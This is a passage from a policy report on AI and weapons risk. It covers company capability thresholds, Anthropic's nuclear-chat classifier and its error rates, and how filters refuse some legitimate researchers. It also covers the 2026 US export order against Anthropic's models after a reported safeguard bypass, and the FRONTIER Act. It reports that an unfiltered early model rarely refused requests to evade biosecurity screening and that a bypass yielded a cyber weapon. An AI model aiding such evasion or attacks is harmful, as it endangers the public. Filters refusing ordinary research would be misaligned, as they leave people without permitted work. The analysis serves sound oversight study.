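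The events of 2026 support covering more risks than CBRN weapons. The incidents that occupied the Commission were cyberattacks and failures of control, and a law limited to CBRN weapons would have given it no basis for asking about them. Much of the work also applies to every risk at once, such as protecting model weights or giving outsiders access for testing. Including manipulation is harder to justify, because no treaty defines it, people disagree about where persuasion ends, and judging it leaves a small office less time for weapons.

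There is weaker support for covering more models. In a statement reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the experts who led the drafting wrote that they had assumed only five to 15 companies would be subject to these duties. They warned that hundreds of models could pass 10^25 operations within a few years and asked the Commission to update the threshold or take capabilities into account. Many of those models will be weaker than ones anybody can already download, so a full weapons assessment of each would reveal little.

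Raising the threshold to 10^26 would probably weaken protection against weapons only slightly, because the Commission could still designate a smaller model that turned out to be dangerous. But the Commission would first have to find out about the model, and developers of models below the new threshold would no longer have to notify it automatically.

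## Developers' own limits and the nuclear classifier

The state laws and the EU code let large developers set their own capability thresholds, so what these rules restrict depends largely on how a few companies define dangerous help with weapons.

### How the companies define the danger

The table compares the weapons thresholds set by Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The first two sets come from Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) and OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), and Google DeepMind's are taken from quotations in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026). OpenAI was rewriting its framework in August 2026 (Constantin, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, 2026), but it still rated its November models as High or Critical.

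| | Anthropic (July 2026) | OpenAI (April 2025) | Google DeepMind (September 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower threshold | Non-novel weapons: "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" | High: "meaningful counterfactual assistance" to novices making known threats | CBRN uplift level 1: uplift to "low to medium resourced actors" |
| Upper threshold | Novel weapons: "functionally substitute for the scarce human expertise" | Critical: "enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous novel threat vector", or do all the work without a human | None published |
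| Weapons | Chemical and biological | Chemical and biological; nuclear and radiological under study | CBRN |
| Scale of harm | "Catastrophic damages"; for novel weapons, COVID-19 or worse | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars | "Severe scale" |

Anthropic's "non-novel" threshold concerns known weapons and mainly addresses how many people could carry out an attack. A model crosses it if it can significantly help people with, for example, an undergraduate science degree to make or obtain such a weapon and use it. The "novel" threshold concerns new weapons and mainly addresses how bad an attack could be. A model crosses it if it can replace a world-class specialist, at every stage from design to use, for a team with millions of dollars and the support of recent PhDs from leading universities. With only the AI of 2023, this team would have to recruit one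 of perhaps a few hundred such specialists.

OpenAI separates High from Critical in much the same way. It compares a model with the tools available in 2021, before modern chatbots, so its baseline stays fixed as free models improve. OpenAI could therefore rate a new model High even if it only matches a free one.

Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has a threshold for radiological or nuclear weapons, although Anthropic's 2025 policy had one for CBRN weapons in general. OpenAI also uses its biology tests to judge chemistry, because biological weapons could do more harm. Those tests could miss a model that was unusually good at chemistry. The lack of a radiological threshold is also a concern, because Gupta and colleagues found material uplift only for radiological weapons in their trial of attack planning.

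### Separate documents for the law

An attack that killed 60 people would be a catastrophe under California's law but would fall far short of OpenAI's definition of severe harm. OpenAI has therefore written a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to comply with the California law and the EU code. It defines harm much more broadly, using casualty and damage figures close to California's. But the abilities OpenAI looks for have hardly changed, because the second and third of the framework's three tiers keep the High and Critical definitions almost word for word.

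The tiers also help define "expert-level assistance", which the state laws leave undefined. OpenAI's examples for the lowest tier include step-by-step guidance with specific parameters and help with common failures. The second tier covers advice similar to an expert's, including accurate troubleshooting. A model that diagnoses a failed laboratory procedure could fit either tier, so OpenAI has considerable freedom to decide how the law applies to it.

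Anthropic also deals with California's requirements in separate documents. The fine for breaking a published framework may therefore not apply to promises a company makes only in its voluntary policy. For example, OpenAI promises in its Preparedness Framework to halt development of a Critical model until it has specified adequate safeguards, but in the safeguards section of its legal framework it promises only not to release a model whose remaining risk is unacceptable. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) note in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* that nobody yet knows what would count as a violation even of the legal documents.

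### Safeguards without proof

In May 2025 Anthropic switched on its ASL-3 protections for Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model had crossed the non-novel threshold. These protections include filters on dangerous conversations, tighter security and a continuing search for jailbreaks (ways around the safeguards). Anthropic called the decision provisional and precautionary.

OpenAI did the same that July with a model that could browse the web and run code. Its *ChatGPT agent System Card* said the company would treat the launch as High for biology and chemistry. When OpenAI released GPT-5 the next month, it said it had no "definitive evidence" that the model met the threshold. OpenAI's *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* explained that the company's assessments rest on "hard-to-test assumptions" about how someone would make a biological weapon, and that it preferred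 to prepare early.

In the same month that it activated the protections, Anthropic also loosened its security standard, which no longer had to stop sophisticated insiders from stealing the model. It reasoned that a catastrophe would probably require many people to have access to an unguarded model, and that a widely shared jailbreak was more likely than theft to give them that access. This reasoning fits a threat from novices, but it is less reassuring about a capable group that needs only one stolen copy.

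Companies tend to keep the precautionary label once they have applied it, because models now do too well on the available tests for a company to clear them. OpenAI accepts that a high score does not prove a model has reached a threshold, but it has kept treating its new models as High. The label therefore gives little information about how one model differs from the next.

### What happened in 2026

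In April 2026, Anthropic kept the non-novel designation for Claude Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview, and judged that neither had crossed the novel threshold. At the time, a model crossed that threshold if it could "significantly help" a team with expert support develop weapons far more damaging than COVID-19. But Anthropic conceded that this wording, read literally, already applied to Opus 4.7 and "many models".

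Anthropic rewrote the threshold in May. ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification* records that the company presented the change as a clarification. The new text lowers the required damage to the level of COVID-19, but it requires a model to replace a leading specialist, where significant help was previously enough. The second change probably matters more, since current models met the old test for help. Anthropic had a reasonable case that the old wording was poor, because a good literature summary might have satisfied it. Even so, outsiders have little reason to rely on a limit that a company redraws after finding that its models have met it.

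OpenAI's models have stayed at High in biology. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced the company's first Critical rating, which was for cybersecurity. OpenAI released the model with stronger safeguards, which suggests that a Critical rating in biology would not necessarily keep a model off the market. Two more models in November were also rated Critical for cybersecurity and High for biology and chemistry, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026).

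OpenAI is also testing for abilities closer to the Critical level. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes a test of whether a model can predict the outcome of experiments, based on 21 unpublished results from seven academics. Another test, which uses harmless organisms, measures how much of a simulated laboratory workflow the model can carry out alone.

SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests AI models for biological risks, examined one of the November models before its release. Its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) found mixed changes in biological ability but no distinct leap. It also found that an early version, with its outer filters switched off, rarely refused requests for help in evading biosecurity screening. With the full safeguards on, the model refused all such requests, so the filters had hidden a weakness in the model itself. OpenAI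 then supplied a version that refused them all.

Google DeepMind, by contrast, judged in November 2025 that Gemini 3 Pro had not reached its lower threshold. Gemini may have been less capable in biology, or Google DeepMind may have demanded more evidence before treating a model as dangerous. The published thresholds are too vague for an outsider to tell which.

### Can anyone measure these thresholds?

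A threshold for novices should specify who counts as a novice and how many of them a model must help before it reaches the threshold. The commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* points out that OpenAI's High threshold could mean enabling 0.01% of novices or enabling all of them, which would be far more dangerous.

Anterola and colleagues tried to turn the companies' wording into a common minimum based on expected harm. They multiply the number of attempts per year by the chance that an attempt succeeds and the harm a success would do. AI mainly affects the chance of success, which is itself a product:

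chance of success = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₖ

Each p is the chance of completing one stage, given that the attacker has completed the earlier ones. Suppose, with invented figures, that the chances are 50% for planning, 10% for obtaining supplies, 5% for the laboratory work and 20% for delivery. The overall chance of success is then one in 2,000. An AI model that made planning certain to succeed would double that chance, to one in 1,000. A model that instead raised the laboratory stage from 5% to 50% would multiply it by ten, to one in 200.

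A simple ratio makes a poor threshold because, in this example, perfect planning help would count as twofold uplift even though the attack would still almost always fail. Anterola and colleagues would therefore count only uplift at the stages that now stop most attackers, which depend on materials and practical skill. They add that the formula understates the danger when an attacker can complete a stage in several ways. If two independent routes each have a 10% chance of working, the chance that at least one works is 19%.

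Anterola and colleagues could not put real numbers into the formula for biology. There have been almost no sophisticated modern attacks to learn from, and no existing test is hard enough for current models, accepted by several companies and broad enough to cover every stage. Anthropic's trials with experts come closest. Claude Opus 4 multiplied the experts' scores by 1.82 and Opus 4.5 by 1.97, just below the twofold gain that Anthropic had set in advance as a warning sign. Anthropic then judged Opus 4.6 slightly less helpful. The company gave no margins of error, so both the rise and the fall may be due to chance. Anterola and colleagues conclude that the three companies agree on the wording of the lower threshold but have no shared way to measure it.

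Gupta and colleagues made the thresholds measurable by choosing cut-offs before their trial. For chemical, biological and radiological weapons, they defined a non-expert as someone who had taken at least one relevant college course but had not completed a degree in the field. Anthropic's threshold includes people with science degrees, so the same model could count as giving uplift under one definition but not the other.

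The trial also measured expert-level instruction separately from uplift, two things the laws tend to conflate. Gupta and colleagues counted a model as giving expert-level instruction if specialists rated at least 10% of sampled conversations that highly. The model met this threshold for all four kinds of weapon, from 19% for biology to 69% for chemistry, yet it gave material uplift for only one. Excellent instruction may add little to what people can find and use without it. A law whose only test is "expert-level assistance" would therefore cover far more than one whose test is uplift. The 10% threshold came from discussions with specialists, so the method still depends on judgement, though it makes that judgement explicit.

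Stelling and colleagues instead scored what 12 of the frameworks commit companies to do, using 65 criteria drawn from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and the median was 18%. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept, and companies often used words such as "severe" without a way to measure them. Many used phrases such as "may consider" for important decisions, including whether to pause development. A company that matched the best of its peers on every criterion would have scored 54%, so immature science does not fully explain the low scores. The scores measure only written commitments, and a company may do more or less than it writes.

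The scores also predate February 2026, when Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) to separate what it will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. For novel weapons, Anthropic recommends that all developers secure their models against well-funded attackers, but says it cannot promise to meet that standard if its competitors don't. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that the company still commits to at least ASL-3 protections whatever other companies do.

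### A classifier for nuclear weapons

Anthropic has taken a narrower approach to nuclear weapons. In August 2025 it announced a classifier it had built with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the US Energy Department that looks after the country's nuclear weapons. Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025) describes the classifier as an attempt to tell a scientist asking about reactors from a spy seeking weapons secrets.

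The company needed the government because of secrecy law. Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, information about designing or making nuclear weapons is "Restricted Data" unless the government declassifies it. The rule can cover information that someone works out without access to government secrets. In 1979 the government used it to stop a magazine from publishing an article on the hydrogen bomb. The government dropped the case when similar material appeared elsewhere, so the courts never settled how far the rule extends.

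A company can hire virologists to write and grade biology questions, largely from published research. It cannot do the same for nuclear weapon design, because the correct answers are secret and its staff would need security clearances to handle them. Even telling an uncleared employee which of a model's answers were right could reveal a secret. OpenAI also writes in its Frontier Governance Framework that nobody can fully study these risks outside a classified setting.

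Anthropic's *Nuclear safeguards for AI* describes how the two sides worked around this. NNSA staff spent a year probing Claude for dangerous answers in a secure environment, then drew up a list of warning signs that they could legally share. Anthropic used the list to build the classifier. FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* reports that Anthropic generated more than 300 artificial prompts for testing, instead of using real conversations, to protect its users' privacy. The NNSA checked whether the classifier had labelled the prompts correctly.

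The classifier caught 94.8% of the concerning prompts, raised no false alarms and was right about 96.2% of all prompts. These figures also reveal roughly how many harmless prompts the test contained. Since there were no false alarms, all the errors, 3.8% of the total, were concerning prompts that the classifier missed. It missed 5.2% of the concerning prompts, so the share of prompts that were concerning was about

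3.8 ÷ 5.2 ≈ 73%

Only about 80 of the 300 prompts would therefore have been harmless. Even with no false alarms among those 80, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as nearly 4%, at the usual 95% confidence level.

Even a much lower false-alarm rate can produce mostly wrong flags when real threats are rare. Suppose Claude's users have 100,000 harmless conversations about nuclear topics and ten dangerous ones. A rate of 1% would produce 1,000 wrong flags alongside nine or ten correct ones.

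The classifier did raise false alarms once Anthropic began using it on a share of Claude's traffic. When events in the Middle East drew attention to nuclear weapons, it flagged conversations that were only about the news. A second system, which summarises several flagged conversations together, correctly identified these as harmless. The classifier also caught Anthropic's own testers, who did not know it was running. Their prompts were deliberately alarming, so this does not show that it would catch someone who carefully hid their purpose.

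The announcement doesn't estimate how much Claude could help someone build a nuclear weapon, so it is better evidence that Anthropic can find suspicious conversations than of how dangerous those conversations are. Still, the classifier is a good example of a narrow limit. It targets knowledge that the law already restricts, it does not restrict discussion of reactors, medicine or arms policy, and a mistaken flag that leads only to a review harms the user less than a refusal would. Anthropic has offered to share the method with other developers through the Frontier Model Forum. The method would not help with open-weight models, and a developer outside the United States might get no help from the NNSA.

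### The cost to legitimate researchers

Harmful requests are harder to separate from legitimate ones in biology and chemistry than in the nuclear field, because much of the knowledge is public and dual-use. A filter strict enough to stop most attackers will also refuse some students and researchers. Anthropic published a false-alarm rate for its nuclear classifier, but comparable figures for biology and chemistry are hard to find, so outsiders cannot judge how much useful work the filters prevent.

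Developers' protections will probably block more legitimate research as models improve. If one of its models crosses the novel threshold, Anthropic plans to extend its protections to a wider range of uses. The additional requests affected would come mostly from experts, whose legitimate research is hardest to distinguish from weapons work.

Companies have responded with verified access, which lets approved researchers use a model with fewer restrictions. Anthropic's policy history (2026) describes a 2024 plan to vet partners on their trustworthiness and the benefits of their work. Anthropic's current protections allow exemptions from the filters for trusted users. OpenAI introduced GPT-Rosalind, a model for biology and drug research, in April 2026, according to its *Biodefense in the Intelligence Age* (2026). Tokenfeed's *OpenAI builds the cure for the disease it might enable* reports that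 the company followed this in May with a version for trusted developers of biological defences.

Vetting restores some of the evidence about purpose that the weapons treaties rely on, because the company can consider who is asking and why. But it favours scientists at well-known institutions over students, small laboratories and researchers in countries the company does not serve. Credentials are also weak evidence of good intentions. Some of the scientists in the five cases that Anthropic disclosed in September 2026 might have passed a basic check. A malicious expert with approval could do more with an unfiltered model than a novice could, so the company would still have to monitor approved users.

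## Export controls on model weights and on Anthropic's models

Export controls determine who may use a technology mainly by nationality and destination, whereas companies that vet their users look at each person's work and purpose. In June 2026 the US government used export controls to cut foreigners off from two of Anthropic's models, under a part of the rules first written to keep supplies away from weapons programmes.

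### Catch-all controls

Export controls normally rely on a list of items, and a company may need a licence to ship a listed item abroad. The weakness of this method became clear around the time of the 1991 Gulf War. *"Catch All" Controls*, a Commerce Department speech, describes the discovery that Iraq had made chemical and biological weapons and missiles with low-level dual-use items. Listing every pump and common chemical would have severely hampered ordinary trade.

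The United States responded in December 1990 with the Enhanced Proliferation Control Initiative. According to the White House announcement, it put 50 chemicals under worldwide control and extended licensing to exports that might contribute to weapons development. These catch-all controls can apply to an unlisted item if it is going to a weapons programme. Like the Chemical Weapons Convention, they depend on the item's intended use.

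The controls are now in Part 744 of the Export Administration Regulations, which the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers. The White House's *Public Papers of the Presidents of the United States* (1991) says they applied when exporters "know or are informed" that they would be assisting a weapons programme. The second condition is the basis of the "is informed" letter, in which BIS privately tells a company that it now needs a licence for certain exports. The requirement applies immediately, without a public rule or comment period. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* notes that Commerce has sent such letters fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese buyers.

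Part 744 originally covered nuclear weapons, missiles, and chemical and biological weapons, and *End-Use and End-User Based Export Controls, Including U.S. Persons Activities Controls* (2024), from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), describes how it expanded. A 2018 statute let the government also control Americans' dealings with foreign military intelligence services, and in January 2021 BIS added § 744.22, which covers exports that might support those services. BIS's published text of that section allows an "is informed" letter where there is an "unacceptable risk" of military-intelligence use in countries such as China, Russia, Venezuela, Iran and North Korea. It does not require a connection to weapons of mass destruction.

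### The AI Diffusion Rule

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) first tried to control AI models by listing them as controlled items. Its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, came out in the last week of the Biden administration. Most of it concerned advanced chips, but it also created a control category, 4E091, for the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations. BIS justified this category partly by the risk that such models could make weapons of mass destruction easier to develop, and also cited the risks of cyberattacks and mass surveillance.

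Export law suits model weights fairly well because they are files that a company can send abroad and a recipient can copy. As a way to prevent help with weapons, though, the rule had the same weakness as other compute thresholds.

The rule did not cover open-weight models or closed models less powerful than the best open one. This limit fits NTIA's idea of marginal risk. Each advance in open models would therefore have narrowed the rule's coverage, regardless of what those models could do.

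Companies had 120 days, until 15 May 2025, to comply with most of the rule. On 13 May Commerce announced that it would rescind the rule, saying it "would have stifled American innovation" and burdened companies with new requirements. Reddie (2026) notes in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* that BIS was not enforcing category 4E091 a year later. Commerce therefore had no working list entry when it wanted to restrict a model in June 2026, and it used a letter instead.

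### The directive of 12 June

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share one underlying model, on 9 June 2026. It released Fable 5 to the public with strong safeguards, including limits on sensitive biology and chemistry. It gave Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, to a small group of partners who use it to defend software. Researchers at Amazon then found a way to bypass some of Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards, and the government learned of their report.

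Three days after the release, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic, requiring it to get a licence before giving either model to any "foreign person" in any country, including the United States. He threatened criminal and civil penalties, and did not explain why he was imposing the requirement. *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a Bloomberg report carried by News Times, quotes the letter.

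The order did not cover US citizens or permanent residents, but Anthropic switched both models off for everybody because it could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls the order the first known use of US export controls against a particular frontier model. The law firm warned companies that a foreign employee could reach a controlled model indirectly, through any internal tool that passed requests to it.

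The alarm was about cyberattacks, and neither side cited CBRN weapons in its public explanations. Commerce relied on § 744.22, the military-intelligence section. The case therefore does not test a weapons-based rule, and it is not proof that fear of bioweapons led to the shutdown of a general model. It is better evidence of how the legal power has widened. That power was created for weapons programmes and had already been extended to military intelligence when Commerce used it against a commercial product with a cybersecurity flaw.

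The government could plausibly send a similar letter about biological weapons, and that letter would have a stronger legal basis in one respect. Part 744's section on chemical and biological weapons applies to programmes anywhere in the world, so it would support a worldwide order better than a section that names a handful of countries. The government could also cite Anthropic's and OpenAI's own precautionary safeguards as a sign of unacceptable risk.

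### Does using a model count as an export?

Under the "deemed export" rule, releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreigner in the United States counts as exporting it to that person's home country. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) distinguishes three things that Commerce might have been controlling: the model's weights, its answers, and access to it.

Rozenshtein thinks export controls apply most clearly to cases like a Canadian engineer at Anthropic who works directly with the weights, because the weights are the technology itself. But a control limited to weights would not affect customers, since the files stay on the company's servers, and it could deny access to some of the people needed to repair the safeguards.

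An Indian student in Ohio who sends Fable 5 a question is a much harder case for the government. The student gets an answer but never sees the weights, architecture or source code. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that BIS wrote in 2016 that "potential access" to a technology does not release it, and that BIS has treated cloud computing as a service outside the regulations. Commerce could reply that a rival can extract much of a model's ability by training another model on its answers to huge numbers of questions, a practice called distillation, which Anthropic has accused Chinese laboratories of using. However, the deemed-export rule expressly excludes object code, the form of a program that computers run, even though a determined engineer can reconstruct the source code from it. If that possibility does not make sharing object code a controlled release, the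 possibility of distillation probably should not make a chatbot's answers one.

When a programmer in Lyon uses a model, its answer crosses the border. Rozenshtein suggests that the answer could itself be controlled "technology" if it contained information necessary to develop or use a controlled item. This theory would suit a weapons case well, since advice on producing a controlled item might qualify. But it would support restrictions on particular answers, and Lutnick's letter named whole models. To justify a ban on all foreign access, Commerce would have to show that Anthropic's filters could not be relied on to block dangerous answers.

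Congress seems to have doubted that existing law covered remote use. In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to foreigners who use controlled US technology over the internet.

The order relied on Section 744.22, which concerns the military intelligence services of listed countries, yet it applied equally to a French hospital, whose licence application would on paper have faced a presumption of denial. In *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026), two House Democrats and two House Republicans asked Lutnick for the facts behind the supposed military-intelligence risk. They also asked whether Commerce had followed the interagency and public notice process in a statute on emerging technologies that it had cited. The company Legion Legaltech sued on 23 June, arguing among other things that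 a model's output is informational material with special legal protection.

Rozenshtein, writing before the letter became public, thought the government's legal authority was at least plausible. The later Harvard essay, written with access to the letter, called that authority "novel and uncertain". The Harvard essay is more persuasive because it addresses the section Commerce actually used.

### The dispute over the danger

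David Sacks, formerly the White House's lead AI adviser, gave the fullest version of the government's case. According to Rozenshtein, Sacks said that a trusted partner of both the government and Anthropic had shown that someone could bypass Fable 5's safeguards and get a working cyber weapon. He said the administration asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and used export controls only when the company refused. Lawrence (2026), in *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, quotes a senior official who gave a similar account.

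Anthropic replied that the bypass gave an attacker almost nothing new. It tested eight other models, including its own small Haiku 4.5 and one from the Chinese company Moonshot, and all of them reproduced the one attack demonstrated in Amazon's report. Fable 5 gave little uplift over these models, which stayed on sale throughout.

Anthropic had an obvious interest in that conclusion, but outside specialists agreed. Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, organised an open letter arguing that other leading models had the same weakness. Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026) counted more than 40 signatories by the Sunday after the order, including the computer scientist Paul Vixie and the chief executive of the security company Sophos. Two days later, Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026) put the number at nearly 150. The signatories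 warned that the order had taken the best tools away from defenders, who look for software flaws to repair them.

The comparison with other models is a better reason to dismiss the reported bypass than to dismiss the worry about the model itself. Anthropic says the underlying model finds and exploits vulnerabilities better than all but the most skilled human experts, so a broader bypass could have helped attackers a great deal. Nobody had found one by the end of June, but an official might reasonably have wanted a short pause to check. That would not explain why Commerce restricted only Anthropic, which was already fighting the Pentagon in court over its designation as a supply-chain risk.

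In CSIS's *Anthropic and the Export Control Dilemma*, William Reinsch, who once ran US export controls, compared the order with earlier controls. When the United States restricted night-vision equipment, commercial satellites and encryption too tightly, foreign buyers turned to other suppliers or developed their own. He thought loose controls also carried dangers and doubted that any technical fix would be permanent.

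### How the models came back

Commerce relaxed the order in two steps. On 26 June Lutnick wrote that "appropriate safeguards" were in place for certain trusted partners to use Mythos 5. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* reports that the exemption covered named organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign staff. According to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), Commerce had assessed "diversion risks", and Anthropic had committed to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases". On 30 June Commerce lifted the controls on both models, and Fable 5 was publicly available again the next day.

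By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time. The classifier also interrupted harmless coding work more often, but filtering one behaviour was a far narrower remedy than banning the whole model.

The company also promised to:

- give the government early access to its most capable models and their safeguards, so that officials can test both before release;
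- tell officials quickly about serious jailbreaks and patterns of misuse;
- provide staff and computing power for joint research.

Anthropic began drafting a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft and Google. The first criterion is how much more a jailbreak lets a user do than existing tools, including weaker AI models, already allow. If officials and the company had agreed on such a measure before their dispute in June, they would at least have been arguing about the same question.

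The Commerce Department never published a standard that would let other developers judge whether their own models might be restricted next. Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, blames the lack of a trusted process for evaluating models and the lack of proportionate remedies, which leave officials with emergency controls and private pressure.

In July the head of BIS, Jeffrey Kessler, told a House committee that the decision rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks. He explained that an "is informed" letter, unlike a licence application, does not need sign-off from the State, Defense and Energy Departments (S&P Global, 2026). Kessler pointed companies to the president's June executive order, which sets up voluntary sharing of new models before release. OpenAI had already limited GPT-5.6 to vetted partners at the government's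 request (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). Kessler said developers now knew that BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not follow the voluntary path.

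## US federal orders and bills in 2026

In June 2026, President Trump issued the executive order that created the voluntary path Kessler recommended. The order invites developers to give the government access to their most capable models up to 30 days before release, and it states that it creates no licensing requirement. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) still calls this a licensing system in practice, because officials also restricted Anthropic's models and asked OpenAI to limit one of its own.

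The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) leads the government's unclassified tests of AI models for national security risks. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick created it in 2025 out of the Biden administration's AI Safety Institute. The department's announcement told CAISI to focus on demonstrable risks and gave cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons as examples, but not radiological or nuclear weapons. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* points out that no statute establishes the office. A commerce secretary could therefore close it or change its priorities without asking Congress.

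The Information reported in early November that the administration was refusing to release information about the voluntary framework. Outsiders therefore cannot tell which weapons tests a model goes through, or what result would lead officials to object.

The White House has since pressed companies harder. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that leading AI executives signed a safety accord with Trump on 29 September, though he had dismissed AI safety warnings as a "hoax" earlier that month. In October the White House announced a Super Intelligence Force under the director of national intelligence, according to *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026). The force has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors. A later president could drop these measures as quickly as Trump dropped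 the Biden order, and several members of Congress have proposed to put testing into law.

### Weapons help in the FRONTIER Act

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) began in June as part of the Great American AI Act, a 269-page discussion draft. On 23 July, Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the draft's frontier provisions as a separate bill.

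The bill's definition of catastrophic risk keeps SB 53's thresholds of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's comparison, *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, the June draft did not require the harm to come from a single incident. The July bill restored that requirement.

SB 53 refers to "expert-level assistance" with a CBRN weapon, while the FRONTIER Act refers to "assistance that is not publicly available" and adds cyber weapons. The new wording could include simple instructions that people cannot get elsewhere, so it might cover the crude chemical attack that SB 53 could miss, but it excludes expert help that anyone can obtain.

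The bill leaves unclear whether help from another chatbot counts as "publicly available". If a free open-weight model already troubleshoots failed experiments as well as a new model does, then on a plain reading that help is public, and the new model poses no catastrophic risk under the weapons clause. But the bill has a separate exclusion, copied from SB 53, for information available in a similar form from a source "other than a foundation model". The drafters evidently did not want developers to escape the rules by pointing to another chatbot, but they put this condition only in the exclusion, so a developer could argue that it does not apply to the weapons clause. If a court agreed, each new open-weight release would reduce the number of closed models that the clause covers.

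### A threshold that officials can only raise

The bill also keeps SB 53's threshold of 10^26 operations. A new under secretary of commerce for AI security could raise it but not lower it, and would have to review at least every two years whether an increase was warranted.

This restriction fits badly with the bill's criteria. The official must aim to include models that present catastrophic risk and exclude those that don't, taking into account better algorithms and hardware. Better algorithms would often be a reason to lower the threshold. If a developer matched today's best models in biology with 3 × 10^25 operations, Commerce could not bring the new model under the act without action by Congress. Biological design tools would also stay outside the act, as they do under SB 53.

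A one-way threshold gives smaller companies some certainty, because no official can extend the rules to them. In a statement from his office, Rep. Jay Obernolte described the bill as focusing on the largest developers.

The heavier duties depend on money as well as computation:

- A *large* developer has earned more than $50 million over the past three years and spent at least $1 billion on AI. It must publish and follow a safety framework and hire an auditor each year to check that it has done so.
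- A *very large* developer has earned more than $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion over the same period. It must also hire a government-licensed independent verification organisation to judge whether its safeguards are good enough.

A developer that had spent $9 billion would be exempt from outside assessment of its safeguards, however dangerous its model. For the companies it covers, the assessment requirement goes further than the compliance audits in Illinois.

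### Weighing benefits against catastrophe

Under the verifier's unusual standard, safeguards would be acceptable if a model's "anticipated benefits" outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of each.

A hypothetical model is very good at medical research and slightly useful to someone making a biological weapon. It has a 50% chance of leading to treatments that save 20,000 lives in a year, and a one in 10,000 chance of enabling an attack that kills ten million people. All these figures are invented.

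expected lives saved = 0.5 × 20,000 = 10,000

expected deaths = (1 ÷ 10,000) × 10,000,000 = 1,000

The benefits are ten times the risk, so the model passes without further safeguards. If the chance of an attack is one in 500 instead, expected deaths rise to 20,000 and the model fails. The break-even point is one in 1,000.

A developer could add a filter that removes 90% of the weapons risk but also blocks 5% of the medical benefit. At the higher risk, the filter would reduce expected deaths to 2,000 and expected lives saved to 9,500, so the model would pass. At the lower risk, it would prevent 900 expected deaths and reduce expected lives saved by 500. The filter would still be worthwhile, but the standard wouldn't require it because the model passes without it. A developer with a very beneficial model could therefore leave out precautions that would do more good than harm.

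The bill also uses different baselines for risks and benefits. It excludes publicly available help from a model's risk but counts the model's benefits in full, even if a competitor's model would have led to the same treatments. A poisoning that injures 30 people would not enter the calculation because it falls below the casualty threshold. The bill does not define which benefits count, so a verifier would have to decide whether to weigh office productivity or company profits against deaths.

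The bigger difficulty is that nobody can estimate the weapons probability as precisely as the test requires. Parry and colleagues' forecasters put the chance of any major human-caused outbreak in 2028 at about one in 500. The share of that risk due to one AI model is a guess, and in the example a tenfold error would usually change the result. Making the comparison openly still has some value, because a test that considered only the danger could keep a valuable medical model off the market over a tiny risk.

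If a model failed, the verifier would recommend changes, and the developer would have 14 days to describe what it was doing about them. The model would not automatically come off the market. The bill seems to leave it largely to the Commerce Department to decide, in later rules, when a developer must follow the recommendations.

### Emergency orders

The commerce secretary could suspend or restrict a frontier model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk", including while the developer is still training it or using it internally. A verifier that found such a risk would have to refer it to the secretary within 72 hours.

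The secretary's test does not mention benefits, so the medical model could satisfy the verifier and still face suspension. "Imminent" is also a weaker limit than it sounds, because the bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as a "present or impending" one. If a model poses a material risk today, that risk is arguably "present", even if any attack is years away.

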